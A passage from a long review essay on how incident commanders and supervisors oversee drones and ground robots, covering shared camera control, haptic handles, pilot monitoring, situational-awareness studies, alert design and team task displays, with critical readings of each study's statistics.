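The researchers checked the pictures afterwards for the objects people had named, but they did not report whether responders made fewer mistakes with the tablet. Someone who answers "two punctures" in three seconds may have missed a third. Peschel and colleagues argue that confidence matters because people who believe in their own ability tend to perform better, but that is a general tendency, and self-ratings are a poor guide to awareness. Confidence could even do harm if a responder who is pleased with a well-framed picture stops looking for a puncture outside it.

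Heart rates were about one beat a minute higher with the tablet, but this difference was not significant either. The researchers did not measure workload with a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX.

### Two people moving one camera

Every responder who could either ask the pilot to move the camera or move it from the tablet did both. Each of them at least once asked for a tilt or zoom while trying to make the same movement on the tablet. The camera then went further than the responder wanted, and the responder or the pilot had to bring it back. Peschel and colleagues think this is why the tablet did no better than even for tilting and zooming.

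Suppose the drone is hovering at 50 feet, as it did in these flights, with its camera pointing 45 degrees down. The responder wants the camera ten degrees lower, swipes that far and says "tilt camera down", and the pilot lowers it by another ten. The centre of the picture is now nearly four metres closer to the drone than the responder intended. When the camera is zoomed in, that can be enough to put the puncture out of view. If the responder and the pilot both correct the error, they can overshoot in the other direction.

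A third person watching the video would see the camera swing past the target and back but wouldn't know why. A commander might mistake this for a deliberate search or a fault in the drone.

The obvious remedy is to let one person control the camera at a time and show everyone who that is. In a noisy command post, the two could also announce who has control ("my camera", "your camera"). *Periscope* (2023) takes a similar approach to a camera on a robot arm, which a remote helper uses to guide a worker. The helper and the worker may each need to change the view at different points, so the system has modes that divide control between them and the robot. But in an emergency, someone may forget which mode is active and swipe to move a camera that no longer responds.

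The team also needs to be clear about who should control the camera by default. *Ownership and control of point of view in remote assistance* (Lanir, Stone and colleagues, 2013) compared giving control to a remote helper with giving it to the worker on the spot. Giving it to the helper generally worked better when the helper had most of the knowledge. At a derailment, that favours the hazardous-materials specialist, who knows what a leaking valve looks like. The pilot knows where the drone can safely go, which is a good reason to keep flying separate from camera control.

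### Did commanders really want control?

Six of the ten responders in the second study had command experience, for example as a fire captain or medical team leader. The other four had roles such as technician or equipment specialist. Peschel and colleagues report that those with command experience wanted to share control of the camera, while the others preferred to ask the pilot. They call this the "Commander Effect" and consider it their most significant finding.

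The correlation between command experience and thinking the team did best with the tablet was 1.00, which means all six commanders chose the tablet and all four others chose asking. If six of the ten had picked the tablet at random, the chance that those six would be exactly the commanders is 1 in 210.

The results for capturing images are less consistent. The article again gives a correlation of 1.00, yet nine of the ten responders (90%) were most confident taking pictures with the tablet. Those nine must include at least three of the four responders without command experience, so the correlation between command experience and choosing the tablet could be no higher than about 0.41. The published 1.00 may instead refer to a separate question about the team's ability to capture images, on which 60% chose the tablet. In either case, it is too simple to say that people without command experience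 would rather ask.

Tilting the camera is an exception to the pattern among the commanders as well, since two of the six preferred to ask the pilot to do it. Half of all ten favoured the tablet, so one of the four others must have wanted to tilt the camera himself.

The apparent effect of rank may also have had another cause. Six of the ten had controlled a remote camera before, and two had never used a touchscreen phone or tablet. If the experienced camera users were mostly the commanders, practice could explain the preference. Two responders had to use other fingers or a knuckle because their fingers were too calloused for the screen to register properly. A technician who does more manual work than a captain might prefer asking for that reason alone. Peschel also found that people who expected to maintain the drone themselves thought they performed better by asking, though this was unrelated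 to command experience.

The first study suggests the opposite. Most of its 16 responders held or had held senior supervisory posts, and they preferred asking over controlling the camera themselves. Peschel's explanation at the time was that supervisors may be more comfortable giving instructions than doing technical tasks. A few months later, after ten more responders, the finding was that commanders want the controls. Both findings could be true if commanders like using the camera control when it works and go back to giving orders when it lags. In that case, the quality of the tablet matters more than the officer's rank. A department shouldn't issue tablets by rank on this evidence, but it could let each officer try both ways during training.

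### Steering the camera while overseeing everything else

The responders had no other duties during the experiment. The experimenter told them they need not pay attention while the drone flew between its three hover points, and nobody radioed them about a second leak or an exhausted crew. Even so, Peschel had to remind almost all of them to stay on task, because they were fascinated by the view. Some who were asked to look for spills looked instead for the placards that identify a wagon's contents, because they thought the placards mattered more.

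They may have been right about the placards, and that kind of judgement is a good reason to have a specialist control the camera. Giving a commander that control is riskier, because aiming a camera involves a steady run of small decisions, and each one takes attention from the rest of the incident. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* lists these decisions as whether to move the robot, turn the camera, switch views or stop to work out where things are.

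Video can narrow a commander's attention even when the commander can't control the camera. In *Seeing is believing*, McGuirl, Sarter and Woods (2008) had emergency managers respond to a simulated disaster with live images like those a drone would send. A later account of the experiment, *Effects of Real-time Imaging on Decision-Making in a Simulated Incident Command Task*, reports that nearly all of the eight incident commanders missed important changes that the images did not show but other sources available to them did. In 2016 McGuirl wrote, in Cognitive Work Systems' *What's the best use of drones during large scale incidents?*, that the commanders had relied too much on what they could see. The sample was small, but the participants were doing a commander's job, unlike the responders at Disaster City.

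Camera control could make the commander even more likely to keep watching the tablet and miss events outside the picture. It might also help a little, because the commander could check a detail in five seconds instead of talking the pilot through it. None of the experiments covered here measured which effect is larger. Researchers could do so by having commanders run a whole incident with or without camera control, placing some important events outside the picture, and pausing to ask the commanders what they know.

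Responders in these studies also didn't ask the way a commander normally would. They worked from a list of commands such as "tilt camera up" and "zoom camera in", and in the first study the pilot was told not to anticipate what they wanted. They were still directing the camera's movements themselves. A commander would more naturally say "Find out if that tanker is leaking" and go back to the map, leaving the search to someone with time for it. Neither study tested that kind of asking. If a command post has a watcher beside the commander, as Bhela recommends for police, the watcher could hold the tablet and turn the commander's question into camera movements.

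Designers still want to give commanders the controls. *HADRON* (2024), a plan for military drones that untrained people can use, includes a tablet for a field or naval commander who needs "direct control of a drone for tactical decisions". The paper describes the design but does not test what the commander would stop noticing while controlling the drone.

Every responder in the second study talked to the pilot, even those who liked having the controls, and Peschel concludes that mission specialists want a separate human pilot. Neither study included a flight without one, so they can't show how responders would manage without a pilot. This gap matters more now that a police pilot with several drones in the air may be slow to answer. In *Roger That*, Lautenbach and Cauchard (2026) studied firefighters' views on bringing drones into their radio communication. A drone that obeys spoken requests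 from anyone on the channel would need the same rule as the tablet about who controls the camera.

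## Letting a supervisor feel the steering of an automatic system

The tablet at Disaster City gave responders some control of the camera. A moving handle can let a supervisor feel how another person or software is steering, without giving the supervisor any control. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tested a handle that moved under the supervisor's resting hand.

The driver of a machine knows each command before the machine responds, because the brain keeps a copy of the orders it sends to the muscles and the driver can feel where their hand is. This is why drivers rarely get carsick but passengers often do. A supervisor normally sees only what the machine has already done. Gilbert and colleagues expected that feeling the command would help a supervisor anticipate the machine's response and work out the goal of the driver or the automation.

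### Working out the target from the command

The researchers first simulated a supervisor watching a cursor chase a moving target. The supervisor can see the cursor and has to estimate where the target is. The controller, a standard model of a skilled human driver that here stands in for automation, moves a handle in proportion to the gap between the two, and the handle sets the cursor's speed:

command = 4.3 × (target position − cursor position)

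If positions are in centimetres, the command is a speed in centimetres per second. The controller reacts 0.14 seconds late, as a person would.

Without the handle, the simulated supervisor assumes that the controller is doing its job and guesses that the target is where the cursor is. A supervisor who can feel the command can work backwards:

estimated target = cursor position + command ÷ 4.3

Suppose the target moves right at a steady 8.6 centimetres a second and the cursor keeps pace two centimetres behind. A supervisor without the handle misjudges the target's position by those two centimetres. A supervisor with the handle feels a command of 8.6, divides it by 4.3 to get the two-centimetre gap, and adds that to the cursor's position to locate the target correctly. This estimate is also briefly wrong when the target changes direction, because the command still reflects the gap 0.14 seconds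 earlier. When the target moved irregularly, feeling the command cut the average error by about 30%, from 0.66 to 0.46.

The method depends on the supervisor knowing how strongly the controller reacts. A supervisor who thought the multiplier was 2.15 would add four centimetres instead of two, ending up as far off as someone who ignored the handle. Nobody does this sum in their head, but a supervisor would need enough practice to sense what a given handle movement means.

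The simulation probably also overstates the benefit. The command sets the cursor's speed, so a person can already infer the command from how fast the cursor moves, but the simulated supervisor without the handle uses only the cursor's position. The handle should help more with a machine that responds slowly. If a drone flying at ten metres a second takes half a second to start turning, the supervisor would feel the turn command five metres before the picture showed the turn.

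### What ten people could feel

The experiment used two identical handles on sliding rails, joined by a bar so they moved together. An experimenter sat at one handle and played the part of the automation. Each of the ten participants, aged 20 to 26, sat at the other handle as the supervisor, behind a barrier that hid the experimenter's screen.

The experimenter's screen showed one target to follow with the cursor. The participant saw the same cursor and three moving targets in different colours, and had to press a key to show which one the experimenter was following. The experimenter's target switched paths only when two paths crossed at similar speeds, so the cursor made no obvious jump. Participants wore headphones playing white noise so they couldn't hear the other handle.

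Each participant did the task in three ways, in random order. In one, the researchers disconnected the bar and the participant's handle stayed still. In another, the participant could see the handle move but didn't touch it. In the third, the participant rested a hand on the handle and let the hand move with it. Each trial lasted 90 seconds.

| Measure (average) | No command shown | Handle visible | Handle felt |
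|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with the right target selected | 86.6% | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Delay in following a switch | 0.61 s | 0.56 s | 0.49 s |
| Experimenter's tracking error | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.45 |

Participants were more accurate when they felt the handle than when they saw it, by about three seconds of correct answers in a 90-second trial. This was the only statistically significant difference. Feeling the handle was also slightly better than having no command, but with ten people that difference could be chance. The experiment shows that touch was a better way to present the command than a handle moving in front of the screen, but it does not show whether a supervisor needs the command.

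The comparison with no command was somewhat biased against the handle. When the handles were joined, the bar's weight and the resistance of the participant's hand made the experimenter follow the target less accurately. A cursor that strays from its target is harder to interpret, regardless of what the supervisor can feel.

The comparison with the visible handle unfairly favoured the felt one, because participants practised feeling the handle before the test but did not practise watching it. Several said they ignored the visible handle or found it distracting, understandably, since it moved in front of a screen they were trying to read. An arrow attached to the cursor might have worked better.

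Participants also said feeling the handle made them more confident. The researchers suspect it helped because everyone had driven the cursor during training and could recognise the movements as ones they might have made. They didn't test anyone without that experience, so it's unclear how much an officer who has never flown a drone would gain.

### Feeling a command and changing it

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, the person feels the automation's command through a motorised wheel or stick and can push back to change it. Gilbert and colleagues instead intend the information to travel only from the automation to the supervisor.

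Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, had 11 people share the steering of a simulated car with an automatic system. The wheel behaved as if a spring were pulling it towards the automation's target angle. Holding it 30 degrees from that angle took about 0.63 newton metres of torque, and the pull never exceeded 0.82 newton metres, so drivers could easily override it. With this help, they followed the centre line at least 30% more accurately. But the automation couldn't detect obstacles on the line, and drivers didn't always override it in time. They hit 2.8% of the obstacles with its help, compared with 0.6% without it.

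Sharing control may keep people more alert than waiting to take over. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people drive a simulated car whose automation sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Under shared control, the driver and the automation steered together continuously. Under "traded" control, which is closer to a supervisor's position, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel hard enough to take over. Drivers reacted significantly faster under shared control. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, since the researchers used a different signal in each mode to decide when a driver had reacted. Drivers said gentle forces on the wheel helped them understand the automation, while strong ones felt intrusive.

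The handle in *Embodied Supervision* was a rigid bar, so participants could have pushed the experimenter's hand. It worked one way only because they obeyed an instruction to stay passive. In a remote version, a motor would move the officer's handle to copy the steering command, and pushing the handle would not affect the robot. This could be dangerous, because an officer who sees the robot heading for a child and shoves the handle may believe for a second or two that the shove has stopped it.

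The same hardware can let a person only feel the steering or also control it. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a steering wheel for teaching racing drivers. At the highest level of assistance, a motor cancels the learner's effort, so the learner feels the steering but can't alter it. At lower levels, the learner gradually gains control. A supervisor's handle with such settings would have to make the current one obvious. *Bring Buttons Back* (2026) proposes physical controls of this kind, which show an automated system's state and what the user can and cannot change. The handle would also need a separate stop button that works in every setting.

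### Does touch spare the eyes?

Griffiths and Gillespie measured how much drivers needed to see by blanking the screen and giving them a one-second glimpse of the road whenever they pressed a key. Drivers asked for 29% fewer glimpses with the motorised wheel. The automation was also doing part of the steering, so this doesn't show that feeling a command reduces the need to look. *Effects of Haptic Feedback in Dual Task Teleoperation of a Mobile Robot* cites a similar result for a robot, in which a wheel that corrected the operator's course reduced collisions and mental demand.

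Vibration is a simpler way to use touch, since it can carry a warning without steering anything. It is still uncommon in remote drone flying, according to *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026). A series of studies on rescue robots tested a belt with eight small motors around the operator's waist. When the robot neared an obstacle, the motor on that side vibrated, more strongly as the gap closed. In every study, the wearer drove the robot and nobody supervised.

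*A Multi-sensorial HRI Interface for Teleoperated Robots* (De Barros, Lindeman and Ward, 2009) reports the first study, in which 27 students searched a simulated building. The belt did not significantly reduce collisions compared with no warning. Some students ignored it until the robot got stuck, and two thought it was too sensitive. Students who had only a warning ring on the screen had the most collisions, but they also had the least experience with video games, and less experienced players generally crashed more.

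*Multi-sensory urban search-and-rescue robotics*, a 2014 summary of the series, describes three later studies. In a simulation with 36 students, the belt reduced collisions by about 30%. In another simulation, using engine and collision sounds along with the belt seemed to reduce collisions further. Repeating the information on the screen as well brought no clear gain and made people feel they had done worse.

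The last study used a real robot and 48 people, and the belt brought no such improvement. Operators spent long periods edging the robot out of tight corners while the belt kept buzzing to warn of walls they already knew were there, and they may have learned to ignore it. Two of the motors had also been in the wrong places for a few participants. People with sound and the belt reported more mental demand than people with sound alone. However, they left fewer questions unanswered in a second visual task than people with only the screen, so the belt and sound together may have freed some visual attention.

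The dissertation behind these studies, *Evaluation of Multi-sensory Feedback in Virtual and Real Remote Environments*, concludes that repeating information through another sense helps only if it improves the operator's perception of something the task requires. A constant warning about a wall the operator already knows about doesn't do this. A handle might do it more often, because it moves only when the command changes. But a robot working its way through rubble needs constant small corrections, and a commander would probably stop noticing those too.

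Practice may matter as much as the design. Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues describe an earlier cockpit design in which a pilot's stick vibrated near the aircraft's limits. It brought no improvement the first time pilots faced an emergency, but it showed some promise for training. An officer who first feels a moving handle during a real incident may gain nothing from it.

### Following a human operator by feel

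Gilbert and colleagues' participants were technically already supervising a human, since an experimenter moved the handle. Airliners offer a more realistic case, in which one pilot flies while the other monitors and takes over if necessary. On many modern aircraft the two control sticks move independently, so the monitoring pilot can't feel what the other is doing.

Wolfert (2024), in *The Effects of Haptic Feedback on a Pilot Monitoring's Performance*, tested 20 airline pilots as monitors in an Airbus A320 simulator. The flying pilot failed to raise the nose before touchdown in some landings and raised it too far in some take-offs.

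| Error | Monitoring pilot prevented it, linked sticks | Monitoring pilot prevented it, independent sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Hard landing | 90% | 10% |
| Tail striking the runway | 70% | 20% |

The monitoring pilots also reported lower workload and better awareness with linked sticks. They looked out of the window more during landings, and those who did so tended to report more spare mental capacity. This is better evidence than the steering-wheel result that touch can free people to look elsewhere, because the other pilot was flying in both conditions.

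But linked sticks also make it easier to take over. The monitoring pilot's stick is already in the position the other pilot has commanded, so there is no sudden jump when control changes hands. This, rather than earlier awareness, may account for some of the prevented accidents. An officer with a one-way handle would not get that benefit.

Uehara and Niedermeier's *Influence of Coupled Sidesticks on the Pilot Monitoring's Awareness During Flare* describes a simulator study in which 12 pilots loosely held a stick that replayed another pilot's landings. All 12 found it useful for perceiving the other pilot's inputs and 11 for anticipating what the aircraft would do, but only nine found it useful for deciding whether to take over. One pilot said that instruments "do not lie", while the movement of a stick is open to interpretation. Another said that it became harder near the ground to interpret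 the stick as well as the instruments and the outside view.

One pilot could easily feel excessive stick movements but said that feeling the stick helped little before a hard landing, when the error was a missing movement. Wolfert's pilots did well in that situation, so people can apparently learn to notice a missing movement, at least when they know exactly when to expect it. A police officer watching a drone search a street does not know when to expect a particular movement.

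Another of Uehara and Niedermeier's pilots described what may be the most useful idea for an officer. When the aircraft drifted off course, the monitoring pilot could tell from the stick whether the flying pilot was already correcting it, and if so could turn to something else. An officer who sees a drone drifting towards a power line could tell in the same way whether the operator has noticed, without interrupting over the radio.

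Nobody appears to have tested this with an officer supervising a remote drone or robot. The monitoring pilots sat in the same cockpit, knew how to fly the aircraft and had no separate operation to run. An officer would also have to cope with transmission delays. If the video arrives two seconds late and the handle data almost at once, the officer will feel a left turn while the screen still shows the drone flying straight. Someone used to this mismatch gets an early warning, but it probably confuses other people. As with the camera tablet, a watcher would be better placed to hold the handle than the commander.

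Gilbert and colleagues planned to replace the experimenter with a motor, then to test the handle with video from automated ground and air vehicles, including several at once. Results from those experiments are hard to find. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly gone in other directions. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), for example, uses touch to tell people in automated cars about the road and traffic while they do something else. Their situation is much like a busy supervisor's, but the cues don't convey the car's steering.

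Even a handle that worked perfectly would convey only how the machine is being steered. The ground commander in Uruzgan could not have learned from it that there were children in the vehicles. It is also of little use when an operator picks a destination and the software drives there, because the supervisor then needs to know the route and the reason for it more than the next small turn.

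## Supervising robots that mostly drive themselves

When software chooses a robot's route, the supervisor's main decision is when to step in. A robot that has stopped may be planning its next move, or it may need help. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2025) tested how experience affects that decision. Participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore tunnels on its own. They could redirect it only by placing a waypoint, a point on the map for it to drive to. Each participant was both operator and supervisor, with nobody in between, and had the full display.

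### Four panels and one chance to help

The left-hand panel held the robot's task list and an emergency stop. The centre showed a three-dimensional map that grew as the robot explored, with the robot's planned path drawn on it. Video from the robot's cameras appeared at the top right, and a panel below it showed the network connection and any errors.

In each of four scenarios, the robot eventually ran into trouble, for example by getting stuck in a narrow tunnel. Everyone saw the same recording, which ended when they placed a waypoint. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

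| Group | People | When they stepped in | Area explored, compared with the robot alone | Average confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 11 | Earliest | No significant difference | 7.0 |
| Intermediate | 11 | Later, closer to the planned failure | Larger | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | Later, closer to the planned failure | Largest | 6.8 |

Novices acted on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or a nearby wall, while more experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. In Endsley's terms, everyone could notice that it had stopped, but experienced people were better at foreseeing whether it would recover. They also gave better help. In one scenario, they pointed the robot away from the trouble, while novices and intermediates sent it into the narrow tunnel.

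Human help generally improved the search in three scenarios, but the robot did better alone in the fourth. It made no serious mistake there until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants caught this. Most of the others had probably used their only waypoint by then.

That one-waypoint rule makes early action look worse than it would in a real mission, where a supervisor could correct a poor instruction. The size of the benefit from experience is also uncertain, because only five participants were experienced and the analysis treated 108 interventions as independent although each person made four. Jiang and colleagues report differences in explored area between some groups at p < 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with their overall test of the groups (p = 0.036). Only 19 people rated their confidence.

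A police commander who is new to a robot may well behave like the novices and confidently order the operator to do something when it stops. The commander could first draw on the operator's experience by asking, "Does it usually get out of this by itself?" But the study scored only explored area, so an unnecessary intervention could only lower the score. When people are near the robot, a needless halt may waste 20 seconds, while a late one may lead to an injury. A new commander should therefore order a halt without hesitation but take more time before choosing a new route.

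### How much a supervisor needs to know

Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* that the awareness a supervisor needs rises and falls during a mission. A capable robot in an easy corridor needs little help, so its supervisor can safely know little about it. The same robot on a rocky slope may need help at any moment. Watching the robot in the corridor more closely than the task requires tires the supervisor and takes time from other work. Designers should therefore try to match what the supervisor knows to what the task requires at that moment, instead of always showing more.

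When there is a mismatch, the supervisor may know more than necessary, know only part of what matters, believe something false, or learn something important late or never. In one case of late awareness, an operator watching another screen was slow to help two robots that were trying to pass each other in a narrow tunnel. In a case of false belief, operators misjudged a rocky slope and took over from a robot that was climbing it slowly. When they forced the robot upwards, it rolled over and broke the drone on its back.

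These examples come from interviews with 16 people who had worked repeatedly with robots in settings such as rescue exercises, farms, mines and factories. All 16 agreed that the awareness they needed varied. Fifteen linked this to how capable the robot's automation was, and 14 to how difficult or critical the task was. However, the interviewers asked how the required level fluctuated, which invited agreement, and 14 of the 16 worked in robotics research or engineering. Senaratne and colleagues acknowledge that nobody gave a specific example of harm from knowing too much, so the claim that more information can hurt is the least supported part of their argument.

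Experiments support the rest of it better. In *FleetScape* (2026), researchers paused a simulation to question people supervising drones. Awareness of the drones' status was lower at all three of Endsley's levels with 10 or 15 drones than with five, while awareness of the mission's progress showed no consistent trend. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched for hazards around a simulated self-driving vehicle and an autonomous drone. They rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, which could meet hazards from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions around the ground vehicle. Both studies show that some scenes demand more of a supervisor, but not that people do better when they know less.

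Better automation doesn't always reduce a supervisor's need for situational awareness. If a robot can decide when to hand over control, the supervisor also has to notice the change and judge whether it was sensible. A lost radio link can leave the supervisor knowing less just when the robot is in more danger.

A supervisor who has stopped watching closely may not notice that the task has become harder. The interviewees dealt with this by keeping a broad picture at all times and looking at the details when a robot behaved unexpectedly. Ten of them regularly scanned their displays, and some kept track of how long it had been since they last looked at each robot. This takes effort and training. Six made time to think by slowing or stopping robots or by dealing with one task first. A commander can do the same by saying "Hold" to the operator, if the robot can wait safely where it is.

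### Summaries of what the scene means

Software can also assess the scene and show the supervisor the result. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) added three scores between 0 and 1 to a robot operator's screen. One rose when the software detected personal belongings, a sign that people might be nearby. Another showed radiation, and the third showed how much noise was affecting the laser sensor the robot used to navigate. A warning sound played each time a score rose.

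Participants supervised a real wheeled robot in a mock disaster site. The robot followed a set route by itself, and they could take over at any time. They had five minutes to find victims and get the robot to the end point. Meanwhile, they had to judge whether pairs of shapes were identical or mirror images, which stood in for a supervisor's other duties. Everyone did one run with the scores and one without, in different layouts.

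Sixteen people took part, and the researchers analysed results from 14. With the scores, people switched control faster when the situation changed (p = 0.04), reported lower workload (p = 0.007) and trusted their own awareness more (p = 0.03). They did not find significantly more victims. The published statistics imply that only three people found more victims in one run than in the other, and all three did better with the scores. Each run had only two victims, so there was little room for improvement.

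Ruan and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not correct for testing 12 measures. None of the results had a p-value below about 0.004, which the usual strict correction would require. They also excluded a woman who never used the autonomous mode because she had "zero trust in any robot system", but some real supervisors will feel the same. The faster reactions may have come from the sound rather than the scores, especially since the training had told people to consider taking over when belongings appeared. Some participants waited for the three-second sound to finish before they acted.

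A summary saves a busy supervisor from studying the video, but a wrong one can mislead. If a survivor is buried with no belongings in view, the software might give the room a score of 0.1, and a commander could conclude that the room is empty. The experiment measured whether people trusted their awareness, not whether it was accurate, so a wrong score might make them just as confident as a correct one. "No belongings detected" would be a safer label than a low score for human activity because it states what the software looked for. The supervisor should also be able to open the image on which the label is based.

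### Recording where attention goes

Instead of summarising the scene, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tried to find out what draws a particular operator's attention. Their tool works in five steps:

1. The operator watches two robots on six video views while an eye tracker records where they look.
2. The tool replays some of the moments when their gaze moved. For each one, the operator records why they left one view and chose the other, whether the move was deliberate, and how clearly they remember it.
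3. A language model groups these reasons into habits, which the operator can correct.
4. A second model suggests reasons for further shifts, and the operator accepts, changes or rejects them.
5. The tool writes a summary of the operator's habits, which a designer could use to adapt the display or the robots' behaviour.

Twelve people new to the task each watched eight minutes of recorded video. The researchers scored each type of robot activity by dividing its share of the glances from one robot to the other by its share of the time. If grasping objects took up 10% of the time but attracted 20% of the glances, it would score 2. Precise gripper movements scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1.

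One participant who watched the videos was bored when a robot got stuck. In Jiang and colleagues' study, that was when participants had to decide whether to help. A supervisor who watches whatever looks interesting could therefore neglect the robot that most needs help. However, the video watchers couldn't intervene, and they might have paid more attention to a stuck robot if they had been responsible for it.

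People who watched the same kind of scene agreed much more about which actions drew their attention (0.54 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the whole group did (0.24). A profile recorded in a kitchen may therefore be of little use for predicting how someone will watch a hallway search. All the participants talked aloud as they watched, which may have changed where they looked.

Participants rated their summaries 5.9 out of 7 on average for being reflective and helpful, but this doesn't show that the summaries were correct. One participant couldn't tell whether the tool had helped them remember or made them "fake remember". The language model's suggestions add to that risk by offering plausible reasons for glances people have forgotten. An eye tracker also can't show whether someone understood what they saw. The colonel at Bagram watched vehicles drive away and believed they were approaching.

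Zhou and colleagues did not test the tool during live supervision or check whether a display adapted to someone's profile helped them notice more. Nine of Senaratne and colleagues' interviewees wanted more immediate help from software that detects when an operator has stared at one thing for too long and reminds them to look around. A badly timed reminder could distract the operator from a robot that needs their full attention.

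### Drawing the planned path

A supervisor who can see the robot's planned path on the map does not have to guess where it will go or ask the operator. If the robot moves at one metre a second and the map shows its next 15 metres, the supervisor has up to 15 seconds' warning that it is heading for two officers.

*Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a display with two lines. The green line shows the overall route, which the software calculates once from known obstacles. The blue line shows the short-range path, which the software keeps recalculating. When the blue line bends away from the green, the robot has probably found something in its way.

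The line does not guarantee where the robot will go, because the map behind it may be out of date. A line that keeps changing is also hard to follow. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) reports that rapid changes in a robot's predicted intent made it harder for people to keep up, and that brief sounds helped. Sparse visual cues increased trust in an ambiguous sorting task, while detailed spoken feedback had a negative effect. Although trust is not the same as understanding, the findings support drawing the path continuously and announcing only important changes, such as a new destination.

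### Asking for confirmation only at set points

A robot that asks for a decision at set points lets its supervisor do other work in between. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes an interface their team developed over several years of robot competitions. In its supervisory mode, the robot works through a visible task list and may ask a person to confirm a possible victim. The supervisor can pause or stop the mission at any time, but the on-screen emergency stop relies on an ordinary network connection, and its designers advise using it only when the situation isn't critical.

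The robot in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) waits for the operator's approval after every step. Such frequent requests suit someone supervising one machine at close quarters, but they would overwhelm a commander running a whole incident.

A wrong answer from a remote agent can be worse than no answer. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, the US transport safety board, the agent answered "No" and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though there was no crash. Waymo had recalled its cars the month before, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

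The car had already stopped safely, and the agent's answer made it move again. The question also asked two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so an agent who was wrong about either would say no. "Are the stop arms out?" would have been easier to answer correctly. Because a wrong "no" could have killed a child, while a wrong "yes" would only have meant a short wait, the software could ask a second person before acting on an answer that lets the car move.

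People may also approve requests without really checking them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a paper on AI systems in finance, notes that the value of human approval varies with workload, familiarity, time and interface design. If one request in 50 is wrong, someone who approves everything without looking will be right 98% of the time. The paper proposes measuring how quickly reviewers approve requests and how often they reject them, and testing reviewers with wrong requests that the system blocks before they do harm. A police service could do the same in training.

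When an operator and a commander supervise the same robot, they also need to agree who answers its questions. If the operator confirms that a room is empty and the commander sees only the robot moving on, the commander won't know that the robot moved on because one person took a quick look at a picture. The commander's display should show the question, the answer and who gave it.

### Raising alerts

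Most people in Jiang and colleagues' simulator study preferred the robot to ask for help rather than having to notice the problem themselves. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) then tested such requests with 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a real four-legged Spot robot. While the robot explored, they also had to check the labels it gave to objects it detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order, one without alerts and two that each used a different kind of alert.

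The simpler kind followed fixed rules, alerting the supervisor when the robot moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The other used software trained on records of simulated missions to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would add. It mostly raised an alert when the robot seemed likely to do poorly alone and help seemed likely to work.

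| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

About nine alerts per session led to no useful help under the fixed rules, versus four under the learned ones. The learned alerts also led to significantly lower workload and more exploration than either alternative. This is good evidence that well-timed alerts help someone with a second task, though the differences in the number and success of alerts only just reached significance.

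A supervisor may wrongly assume that the robot is fine because it hasn't raised an alert. The results don't show how often the robot needed help without raising one. The training rewarded exploration, so a robot driving quickly towards a bystander would seem to be doing well. A police robot would need a separate alert for people in its path. The study also didn't measure awareness, so some of the drop in workload may have come from supervisors watching the robot less.

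Senaratne and colleagues' interviewees warned that people confuse or ignore alert sounds when there are many of them, and that no sound works well in a noisy place. The interviewees suggested short spoken messages such as "low battery going home", and no alert for something the operator has already noticed. Fabian and von Stryk use movement and colour sparingly. A notice slides into view when a task starts, then shows only a small progress bar. When the task ends, the notice changes colour.

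Quiet signals are easy to miss, though. The whole Hector screen changes colour with the robot's mode, but operators still sometimes drove the robot when they meant to move its gripper, causing minor collisions. The designers then gave the gripper mode its own colour. A safety alert should probably stay on screen until someone acknowledges it, and go to a second person if nobody does.

### Showing a team who has which task

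A shared task list shows who is doing what, so people don't have to use radio time to ask. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes one built for the US Air Force. Its users defend a base with uncrewed vehicles that largely direct themselves. When someone orders surveillance of a building, for example, software recommends a vehicle and plans its route.

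The list showed each task as an icon, with the most urgent in the top row. A solid circle around the icon marked the user's own task, a dotted circle marked a teammate's, and a circle with a mixed line marked one they shared. In a 2019 study, 24 people used the list, half with a human teammate and half with an automated one. They rated its overall look and feel 4.4 out of 5 and its ordering of tasks 4.5.

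Their complaints are more useful than these ratings. They said they had to open a separate window to see how much of a task was finished, couldn't easily tell which vehicle actions belonged to which task, and couldn't see at a glance from the circles how much each person had to do. The redesign puts a bar under each icon, with one section for each part of the task, and shades the finished sections. It gives each task and its related vehicle actions the same colour, and sorts the tasks into columns by person. Frost and colleagues had not yet tested the redesign.

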